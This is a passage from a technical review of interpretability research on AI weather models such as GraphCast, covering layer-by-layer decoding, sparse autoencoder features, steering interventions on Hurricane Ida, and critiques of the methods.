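Separate evidence suggests that the progression is real. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, report that GraphCast and Aurora make large-scale changes in early layers and smaller-scale changes in later ones. In workshop slides with the same title, Craig and colleagues describe measuring scale in the latent space, without relying on decoded maps, and finding the same progression in three versions of GraphCast.

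It is less clear why the models work this way. Beylich and colleagues point out that most of the atmosphere's variation is in large patterns, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest. But training scores only the finished forecast, so it doesn't directly reward a model for reducing the error in early layers. Craig and colleagues propose that the latent states behave like particles moving towards the minimum of a learned energy, with the largest movements first, though in their slides they mark a key step in this argument as "not rigorous". The observed order of scales is consistent with both explanations.

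### When the wind comes into balance

The decoded maps also allow a physical check. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the force from high to low pressure nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. This is called geostrophic balance. The team used two ratios, both of which are small when the air is close to balance:

- average speed of the unbalanced part of the wind / average speed of the balanced part
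- average strength of divergence (air spreading out or converging) / average strength of vorticity (air spinning)

The finished forecasts were about as balanced as ERA5 smoothed to the same level of detail. In the unfinished forecasts, patterns larger than about 1,000 km were nearly balanced from the start, with ratios of 0.2 or less. The exception was the wind ratio in ArchesWeather, which started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. In smaller patterns, both ratios fell by about 30 per cent across the blocks. The wind ratio ended close to its ERA5 value, and the divergence ratio ended below its own.

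These blocks all revise a forecast for the same moment, so their successive changes do not simulate air adjusting to pressure. In Hakim and Masanam's test of Pangu-Weather, by contrast, the wind turned over six hours of forecast time. The early balance may also come partly from the decoder, which learned to produce wind and pressure together from latent states that represent realistic weather.

### A tool for browsing GraphCast's latent states

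Intermediate decoding shows what weather a latent state represents, but not what each channel represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents an open-source program for exploring the channels. Even a small version of GraphCast, with 10,242 nodes, produces almost 84 million latent values in one forecast step.

The user chooses a date and circles a feature such as a storm. The program maps the most active channels in that area and can apply a translator to compare different depths of the model. It can also search the globe for nodes with similar latent states. Another option is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of channels that varies most within the circle. The program then maps this combination, called the first principal component, worldwide.

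The team tried it on a trough, a southward dip of low pressure, over North America in March 2016. The first principal component was negative to the west of the trough and positive to the east, and the same pairing appeared at other troughs across the northern mid-latitudes. A day later, the pairs had moved east wherever the low pressure had. The analysis of an Atlantic trough in a June 2017 forecast produced a similar but tilted pair. Three channels, including two of the most important, looked almost the same after block 4 as after block 16, which fits the finding that large patterns form early.

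The component may represent the change GraphCast is about to predict. As a trough moves east, pressure falls ahead of it and rises behind it, which would also produce a pair with opposite signs. Comparing the component with the predicted change over many dates would test this. Tempest and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and intend the tool for generating hypotheses.

The individual channels are harder to interpret. Channel 360, which contributed to the trough pattern, was often strongly active over Africa, and the team could not explain why. It also contributed to a component that followed humidity. The overlap could reflect a physical connection between humidity and troughs, or one channel might help represent several unrelated things. To handle such mixtures, MacMillan and Ouellette used a sparse autoencoder to separate GraphCast's latent state into features.

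### What kind of explanation this is

Layer-by-layer decoding gives more information about a model's internals than an attribution map, because it shows how the forecast develops between input and output. It can also help locate a fault. The changes made by some blocks in Aurora contain a fine checkerboard, and those made by some blocks in ArchesWeather contain larger tiles. Both patterns probably come from the way each model divides the map. An engineer who saw such a pattern in a finished forecast could look for the block where it first appears.

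Decoding the forecast layer by layer shows where in the model a change happens, but it is not a mechanistic explanation. If a front sharpens between blocks 6 and 7, the maps do not show which weights caused the change or what information they used. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly connect the changing state to the model's learned weights. In workshop slides, they describe the limitation as "No direct access to interpretable latent features".

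As with the soil moisture probe, finding information with the translator doesn't prove that the network uses it. Belrose and colleagues tested this in language models. They found the directions in a latent state that most affected the translated prediction, erased them one at a time and measured how much the network's own output changed. In one layer of a language model with 410 million weights, the effects on the translated prediction and on the network's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so directions with a larger effect on one usually had a larger effect on the other.

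Beylich and colleagues report no such test for the weather models. An engineer could run one on GraphCast by erasing the direction that most affects a trough in the map decoded after block 4, running the remaining 12 blocks and checking whether the trough also weakens in the final forecast.

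## Sparse autoencoders and interventions in AI weather models

Channel 360 is one of several channels in GraphCast that help represent both troughs and humidity. In the small version of the model that Tempest and colleagues examined, channels 19, 33, 183, 426 and 464 also ranked among the top six contributors to both patterns in at least one forecast. Interpretability researchers call such a channel a polysemantic neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate the patterns that such a neuron combines.

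### Why neurons mix concepts

The usual explanation is superposition. GraphCast stores 512 numbers at each node, but there are probably far more than 512 weather patterns worth representing. Because few of these patterns occur in the same place at once, the network can represent each one as a direction (a fixed combination of the 512 numbers), even if the directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two numbers per node but represents three things: cyclones as (1, 0), humid air as (0, 1) and sea ice as (0.6, 0.8). A latent state of (3, 4) could then mean 3 units of cyclone plus 4 of humid air, or 5 units of sea ice. Neither number has a clear meaning, because the first responds to both cyclones and sea ice, and the second to both humid air and sea ice. An SAE is trained to explain each state with few directions, which favors sea ice here. That explanation can be wrong, since cyclones usually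 come with humid air.

MacMillan and Ouellette used a type called a TopK SAE, which consists of two steps:

- feature values: α = TopK(W₁(v − b))
- reconstruction: v̂ = W₂α + b

Here v is the latent state at one node and b is a constant offset. The matrix W₁ turns v into 4,096 scores, one for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction, so the second step rebuilds the original state by adding 32 directions, each multiplied by its score. In the two-number example, the scores for cyclone, humid air and sea ice would be 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the largest gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals the original state, (3, 4).

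Training adjusts both matrices to make v̂ as close to v as possible, without labels for storms or anything else. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state over 40 years and recorded the latent states after block 8 of the processor, which gave them 2.39 billion examples. They tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features with 16 to 256 active at a time. Reconstruction got worse as they allowed fewer features. They also had to keep features from "dying", which means never ranking in the top 32, so they added a training penalty that pushes unused features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

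In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire doubts that any of this untangling is necessary. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable and that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. In one well-known image network, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of them. The evidence from GraphCast's neurons is mixed.

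### What GraphCast's features match

Many of the features that MacMillan and Ouellette found vary with the time of day or the season. One is active over deserts in the early morning, and another is active over rainforests during the day. Two features rise and fall over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, so the model may infer it from the weather. As MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the match is only a correlation. Anything that follows the polar seasons would correlate with sea ice. A stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether the features still respond in years with unusually little ice.

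For extreme weather they had labels: maps from a crowdsourced project on which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events (stationary weather patterns that can cause heatwaves). For each feature, they trained a probe to predict from that feature's value alone whether a node lay inside a marked event. They scored the probes with F1, which measures the overlap between prediction and label:

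F1 = 2 × shared nodes / (active nodes + cyclone nodes)

If a feature is active at 30 nodes, a cyclone covers 20 and 12 nodes are in both, then 40 per cent of the active nodes are in the cyclone and the feature covers 60 per cent of the cyclone. F1 is therefore 24/50, or 0.48.

The best cyclone feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. On maps, the feature was active in every major cyclone basin and followed individual storms such as Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the neuron as essentially a random predictor, which is a little harsh because only about one node in 10,000 lay in a cyclone. Flagging every node would give an F1 of about 0.0002, and even a neuron that caught 90 per cent of the cyclone nodes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would score below 0.02. The neuron may therefore carry some information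 about cyclones, but it cannot pick them out. A probe that used all 512 neurons together, like the soil moisture probe of the streamflow network, would be a fairer comparison for the SAE.

The result was different for atmospheric rivers, which Lam and colleagues say bring 30 to 65 per cent of the US West Coast's annual precipitation. Forecasters measure their strength by multiplying wind by humidity at each height and adding up the results. The best neuron scored 0.30 on them, better than one of the SAEs and not far behind the rest. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that rivers are easier for a single neuron to detect because they correlate strongly with water vapour. Cammarata's view therefore fits the rivers better than the cyclones. No feature in any of the dictionaries scored above 0.1 for blocking, so the SAEs did not find everything a meteorologist would look for.

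An SAE will find patterns in any list of numbers. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and attribution methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Searching 4,096 features for the one that best matches a cyclone also involves many comparisons, though an F1 of 0.48 is unlikely to be luck for something as rare as a cyclone.

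As a control, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another SAE on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, which must come from the weather data rather than from anything GraphCast learned. The daily and seasonal features of the trained model are therefore weak evidence of learning. Most of the untrained model's features were active over fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained model looked more like weather. But this comparison was visual and covered the 20 most active features of each model. MacMillan and Ouellette do not report an F1 for the untrained model's best cyclone feature, which would have been more informative.

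### Making Hurricane Ida stronger and weaker

A feature that is active in hurricanes might play no part in forecasting them. To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in August 2021. Their intervention reduces to one line:

new latent state = v + γ × (value of the feature) × (direction of the feature)

A γ of 0.1 makes the feature 10 per cent stronger, and −0.1 makes it 10 per cent weaker. The rest of v stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a γ of zero leaves the forecast unchanged. The intervention does nothing at nodes where the feature is inactive, so it can strengthen a storm but not create one.

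They started the forecast on 28 August, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days, applying the change at every step. They tried seven values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower central pressure. With six of the seven values, the storm kept roughly to its path and died out after landfall, but 0.5 produced a runaway, physically impossible storm. The other cyclones they tried responded much as Ida did.

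The runaway may result from repeating the boost at every step. A stronger storm activates the feature more, and the next step then amplifies a larger value. If every boost carried over in full, a 5 per cent boost would multiply the feature by 7 over 40 steps, and a 50 per cent boost would multiply it by about 11 million. GraphCast evidently damped the small boosts, but not the largest.

MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the physics of real ones. They tested whether air flowing together sideways was balanced by air rising or sinking, and whether the height difference between pressure levels matched the temperature of the air between them. Both relations held about as well as in an ordinary forecast, except at extreme values of γ. The third check was specific to hurricanes:

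g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + f × v

In this equation, v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, g is gravity and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation. At a distance of 50 km and a latitude of 28° north, the pressure surface must rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre away from the eye for a wind of 40 metres per second, and by about 5.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 50 metres per second. So when the wind increases by 25 per cent, the slope must increase by more than 50 per cent, and a model that scaled both by the same percentage would fail the test. GraphCast passed it for intermediate values of γ.

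This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the direction when it forecasts storms, which the soil moisture and layer-decoding studies did not test. It is weaker evidence about what the feature represents. When researchers disturb one layer of a language model, later layers sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. MacMillan and Ouellette accept that the same thing may have happened in GraphCast. Blocks 9 to 16 and the decoder were trained on realistic weather, so they may turn almost any moderate disturbance into balanced wind and pressure. The balance would then come from the later blocks, and the feature might represent something as simple as rotating air. Repeating the three checks after pushing the latent state by the same amount in an unrelated direction would help distinguish these possibilities.

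### Correcting storms that GraphCast makes too weak

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE to work on a known weakness. GraphCast tends to underestimate cyclones that intensify rapidly. They picked one feature that is active where air is rising strongly, which they call the convection feature, and one that is active where air near the surface is spinning. Their intervention acts only on the part of a feature that exceeds its normal level for the place and season:

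new value = old value + (s − 1) × (old value − normal value)

If a feature's value is 10 and its normal value is 4, setting s to 0 returns the feature to 4, and setting s to 2 raises it to 16. The researchers applied the change within 1,500 km of each storm at every step of four-day forecasts for seven cyclones, including Ida.

Returning the convection feature to normal reduced the fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing the same to the spin feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Intervening on control features that are active about as often worldwide changed the fall by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it appears because, inside the storms, the control features had only about 2 per cent of the convection group's activity, so there was almost nothing to remove.

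Amplifying the features brought the storms closer to ERA5. With the best value of s for each storm, the median error in central pressure fell by 51 per cent for the convection feature and 42 per cent for the spin feature. Forecasters could not have known those values in advance, so Gu and Last also chose s for each storm from the results of the other six. They compared the outcome with an ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error in the other six storms to the forecast pressure.

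| Error in central pressure (hPa) | Ida | Haishen | Haiyan | Median of seven storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified forecast | 8.9 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Spin feature amplified | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

In this fairer comparison, the convection feature made the typical forecast worse, because a setting that suits most storms makes Typhoon Haishen far too deep. The spin feature did nearly as well as the bias correction and beat it in three storms. It also has the advantage of changing the whole forecast, including the wind, whereas the correction changes one reported number. However, all the errors are relative to ERA5, whose coarse grid leaves the central pressures of these storms more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. Most of the error relative to the storms' true intensity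 would therefore remain.

The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, because it shows that GraphCast can produce a deeper Ida from the same starting weather if one internal quantity is larger. The information in the starting state is therefore not the only limit. The experiment doesn't explain why the quantity is too small. The training objective might be responsible, since minimising squared error favours less extreme predictions for storms, as it did for record temperatures.

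### Features tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette found that some of GraphCast's features stay active at particular nodes of its mesh whatever the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a 20-sided solid with 12 corners, and the oldest nodes keep long links that newer ones lack. MacMillan and Ouellette considered these constantly active features undesirable for interpretation, but left open whether they harm the forecast.

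Gu and Last tested this by rotating the entire atmosphere. If it shifts 90° to the east, a cyclone feature should move with it, while a feature tied to the mesh should stay in place. Six features stayed in place under all five rotations. Removing one of them increased the error in the two-day forecast of 500 hPa height by 1.5 metres, or 19 per cent, but the increase varied a lot between features and was smaller for most of the six. Removing a feature of similar extent that was tied to land had almost no effect.

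A mechanistic explanation of GraphCast that listed only recognisable weather features would therefore omit parts that the forecast depends on, though how much it depends on them is less certain. A feature that is always on at the same nodes acts rather like a constant, and later blocks have never received a latent state without it, so deleting it might cause errors just as deleting a constant term from an equation would. Replacing the feature with its average value would disturb the model less and would show whether its variations matter. But the land feature also has a fixed pattern, and removing it did no harm, so a fixed pattern alone cannot explain the errors.

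Gu and Last suggest that the mesh features might carry local information around the globe. In a first test, removing one of them barely changed the effect of amplifying the spin feature, so the test did not support the idea.

### Five dictionaries for the same storms

All of these interventions rely on one SAE, and another training run might have produced a different dictionary. To check, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on GraphCast's block 8 that differed only in their random starting values (*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*). They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 points in time.

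Every dictionary contained a feature that followed cyclones, with the best feature's F1 ranging from 0.345 to 0.512. The best feature led the second-best by 0.308 in one dictionary but by only 0.027 in another. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.48, because Liu and colleagues calculated the overlap separately at each time and took the median, and they counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero, without a trained probe. Even the feature that scored 0.512 was unreliable at the start and end of a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian, its overlap reached 0.846 near peak strength but was low while the storm was forming.

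The team also asked how many features share the work of representing a storm's position, its intensity and the shape of its pressure field. They gave each feature a share p of the total score for an attribute and calculated an effective number of features:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

The effective number of features is 4 when four features have equal shares, and about 1.9 when one has 70 per cent and three have 10 per cent each. In the most closely studied dictionary, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure shape and 703 for intensity. Position and pressure shape overlapped in about four features.

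The figure for intensity probably overstates how widely the network spreads that information. A feature scored well if its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, was usually close to the storm's intensity on a similar scale. A feature with a steady, fairly low value in every cyclone could score well without tracking intensity at all. The figures for position and shape are more reliable, and they show that amplifying a single cyclone feature changes only part of what GraphCast represents about a cyclone.

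Liu and colleagues repeated the training at all 16 blocks, for a total of 80 dictionaries. In the first seven blocks, the best cyclone feature matched the storm's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From block 8 onwards, it matched the later position better, and the pressure shape did so from block 9. This agrees with the intermediate decoding of GraphCast, which shows the forecast developing gradually from block to block. The displacement is small, since a storm moving at 5 metres per second travels only about 110 km in six hours, roughly the distance between neighbouring nodes. But it is a median over more than two thousand times and five dictionaries per block, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

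They also cite *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai and colleagues, 2026), in which some features tracked the strength of the rivers and persisted through the model's blocks.

### No single correct dictionary

The differences between the five dictionaries are an example of a general problem. Leask and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025) that SAEs need not recover one basic set of features. Paulo and Belrose showed in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025) that a different random initialization changes the features, particularly in TopK SAEs. Dictionary size also matters. MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores with 2,048 or 4,096 features, and they suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into regional types,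 such as hurricanes and typhoons.

One dictionary might contain the features "cyclone" and "humid air", while another contains "dry cyclone" and "humid cyclone". Both pairs can describe the same latent states. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) offer some reassurance that features which change from run to run can still cover the same region of the latent space.

This weakens any claim that GraphCast "has" a particular feature, but it doesn't invalidate the intervention results. When MacMillan and Ouellette pushed the latent state in a certain direction, Ida strengthened in the forecast, and that holds whether or not another SAE would find the same direction. An auditor monitoring GraphCast with a cyclone feature would still have to keep the same SAE, because retraining it could change what the monitor detects.

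### Are KAN-SAE's features still sparse?

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, tried to get a richer dictionary by changing the SAE. A standard SAE that doesn't use TopK sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Cheon's KAN-SAE passes each feature's score through a separate learned curve, so the result can stay near zero until the score reaches a threshold and then rise steeply. Cheon applied both kinds of SAE, with dictionaries of 1,024 features, to SONNY, a small weather transformer that represents each location with 384 numbers.

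KAN-SAE's main result is that 975 of its features were alive, compared with 566 for the standard SAE. A standard feature counted as alive if it had ever been active, whereas a KAN-SAE feature counted as alive if its curve had a large enough coefficient, with a cut-off of 1.4021 chosen to separate the large coefficients from the small ones. The 72 per cent improvement therefore compares two different quantities, because the second definition depends on the shape of the curve and not on how the feature behaves on weather data. The standard SAE was also a weak baseline because it lacked the extra penalty that MacMillan and Ouellette used to keep features from dying.

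It is unclear whether KAN-SAE's features are still sparse, because Cheon doesn't report how many are active at each location. In GraphCast's SAE, that number is always 32. If hundreds are active everywhere in KAN-SAE, it has lost the sparsity that was supposed to make its features readable. Cheon concludes that KAN-SAE uses fewer active features than the standard version because the sizes of its feature values add up to 111, compared with 147. But this total doesn't determine how many features are active, since a thousand features with values of 0.1 have the same total as ten with values of 10. The median KAN-SAE feature was active on 51 of 53 test days, compared with one day for the standard version. That doesn't settle the question either, since a feature could be active every day at only a handful of the 7,200 locations.

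One feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave, while the standard SAE's best match was over the Middle East. Adding that feature's direction to SONNY's latent state during the heatwave raised the forecast temperature. At the strongest setting, the increase averaged 1.4 °C across Europe and exceeded 3 °C in parts of France and Spain. The warming was almost perfectly proportional to the amount added, which Cheon interprets as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity. It might instead be proportional because the intervention was in SONNY's last full-width block, which leaves little of the network to respond in a complicated way. Cheon reports no control with an unrelated direction.

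### Steering models of other physical systems

Researchers have started to examine scientific models outside weather forecasting as well. King and colleagues (2025), whom Liu and colleagues also cite, applied SAEs to geophysical models. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) examines Walrus, a large transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems, from flowing water to exploding stars.

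Fear and colleagues found directions in Walrus's latent states without using an SAE. They averaged the states over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over simulations with smooth flow. Subtracting the resulting direction from a new simulation's latent states removed its vortices, and adding it to those of a smooth flow created some. Removal alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes, and suppressing every change would also leave the flow smooth. Other directions made fluids mix faster or sped up the whole simulation. Directions from one system also affected simulations of others, including a chemical reaction that involves no flow.

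Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus then simulates a vortex properly or only produces output that looks more like one. The second possibility is hard to rule out, partly because they intervened in the last block before the decoder, so little computation remained within that step to work out the consequences. In experiments within one system, the direction also kept its spatial layout, so it included an average picture of where the vortices had been. They averaged that layout away for other systems, which makes the transfer result more convincing. Checks like those on Hurricane Ida's wind and pressure would help here too.

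Changing a single direction in a model's latent state is not always enough to change a variable the model represents. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes attempts to change a moving object's heading as represented in a video model. The experimenters used probes to find the relevant latent directions, then pushed the state towards a heading of 90°. When they used one to five probes, the heading measured by a separate probe was still more than 50° off on average, but with 20 the error fell to about 12°. If a weather model spreads wind direction or a storm's track across many latent directions in the same way, adjusting one SAE feature would hardly change it.

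### From a feature to a circuit

A feature is one part of a calculation. A circuit is the chain of parts that leads from the inputs to the forecast, and none of these studies of weather models traced a complete one. For Ida, that would mean identifying which temperatures, winds and humidity raise the cyclone feature, which weights in the first eight blocks do this, and how the last eight blocks turn the feature into lower forecast pressure. Researchers would then have to test each link by disabling it.

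Two of the studies partly do this. Gu and Last doubled the activity of groups of convection and spin features in the Ida forecast, and after two days the cyclone feature's total activity was up to 65 per cent higher than in the normal forecast. This is a causal link between features, but the effect passed through several complete forecast steps by an unknown route. Cheon describes a circuit in SONNY in which one early feature excites the heatwave feature and another inhibits it. The evidence is two correlations, 0.90 and −0.90, over 500 days spread across two years. Features that follow summer and winter could produce both. Switching off the early features and checking whether the heatwave feature responds would be a much better test.

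Building circuits from SAE features also faces practical obstacles. GraphCast keeps latent states on the 327,660 links between nodes as well as on the nodes, and recording the link states would take at least ten times as much storage. The SAEs cover only the nodes, so any circuit built from their features would miss information the links carry from block to block. Each SAE also leaves part of the latent state unexplained, and in SONNY the two kinds missed 13 and 16 per cent of the variance. Because Liu and colleagues trained the SAE for each block separately, they cannot tell which feature in block 9 corresponds to a given feature in block 8.

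The laboratories that did most to develop these methods for language models have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing their interactions. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

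Those decisions respond partly to problems that weather models don't have, such as chatbots that reason without writing their reasoning down. GraphCast is far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and meteorologists already know much of what it should be calculating, so tracing a short stretch of a circuit may be feasible. In Hakim and Masanam's tests of Pangu-Weather, a strong storm decayed when they removed the humidity, and nobody could tell why. A researcher could dry the air around Ida in GraphCast's inputs, see whether the convection feature falls, and then restore that feature by hand while leaving the air dry. If the storm recovered, that would be experimental evidence that the convection feature links humidity to the hurricane in GraphCast.
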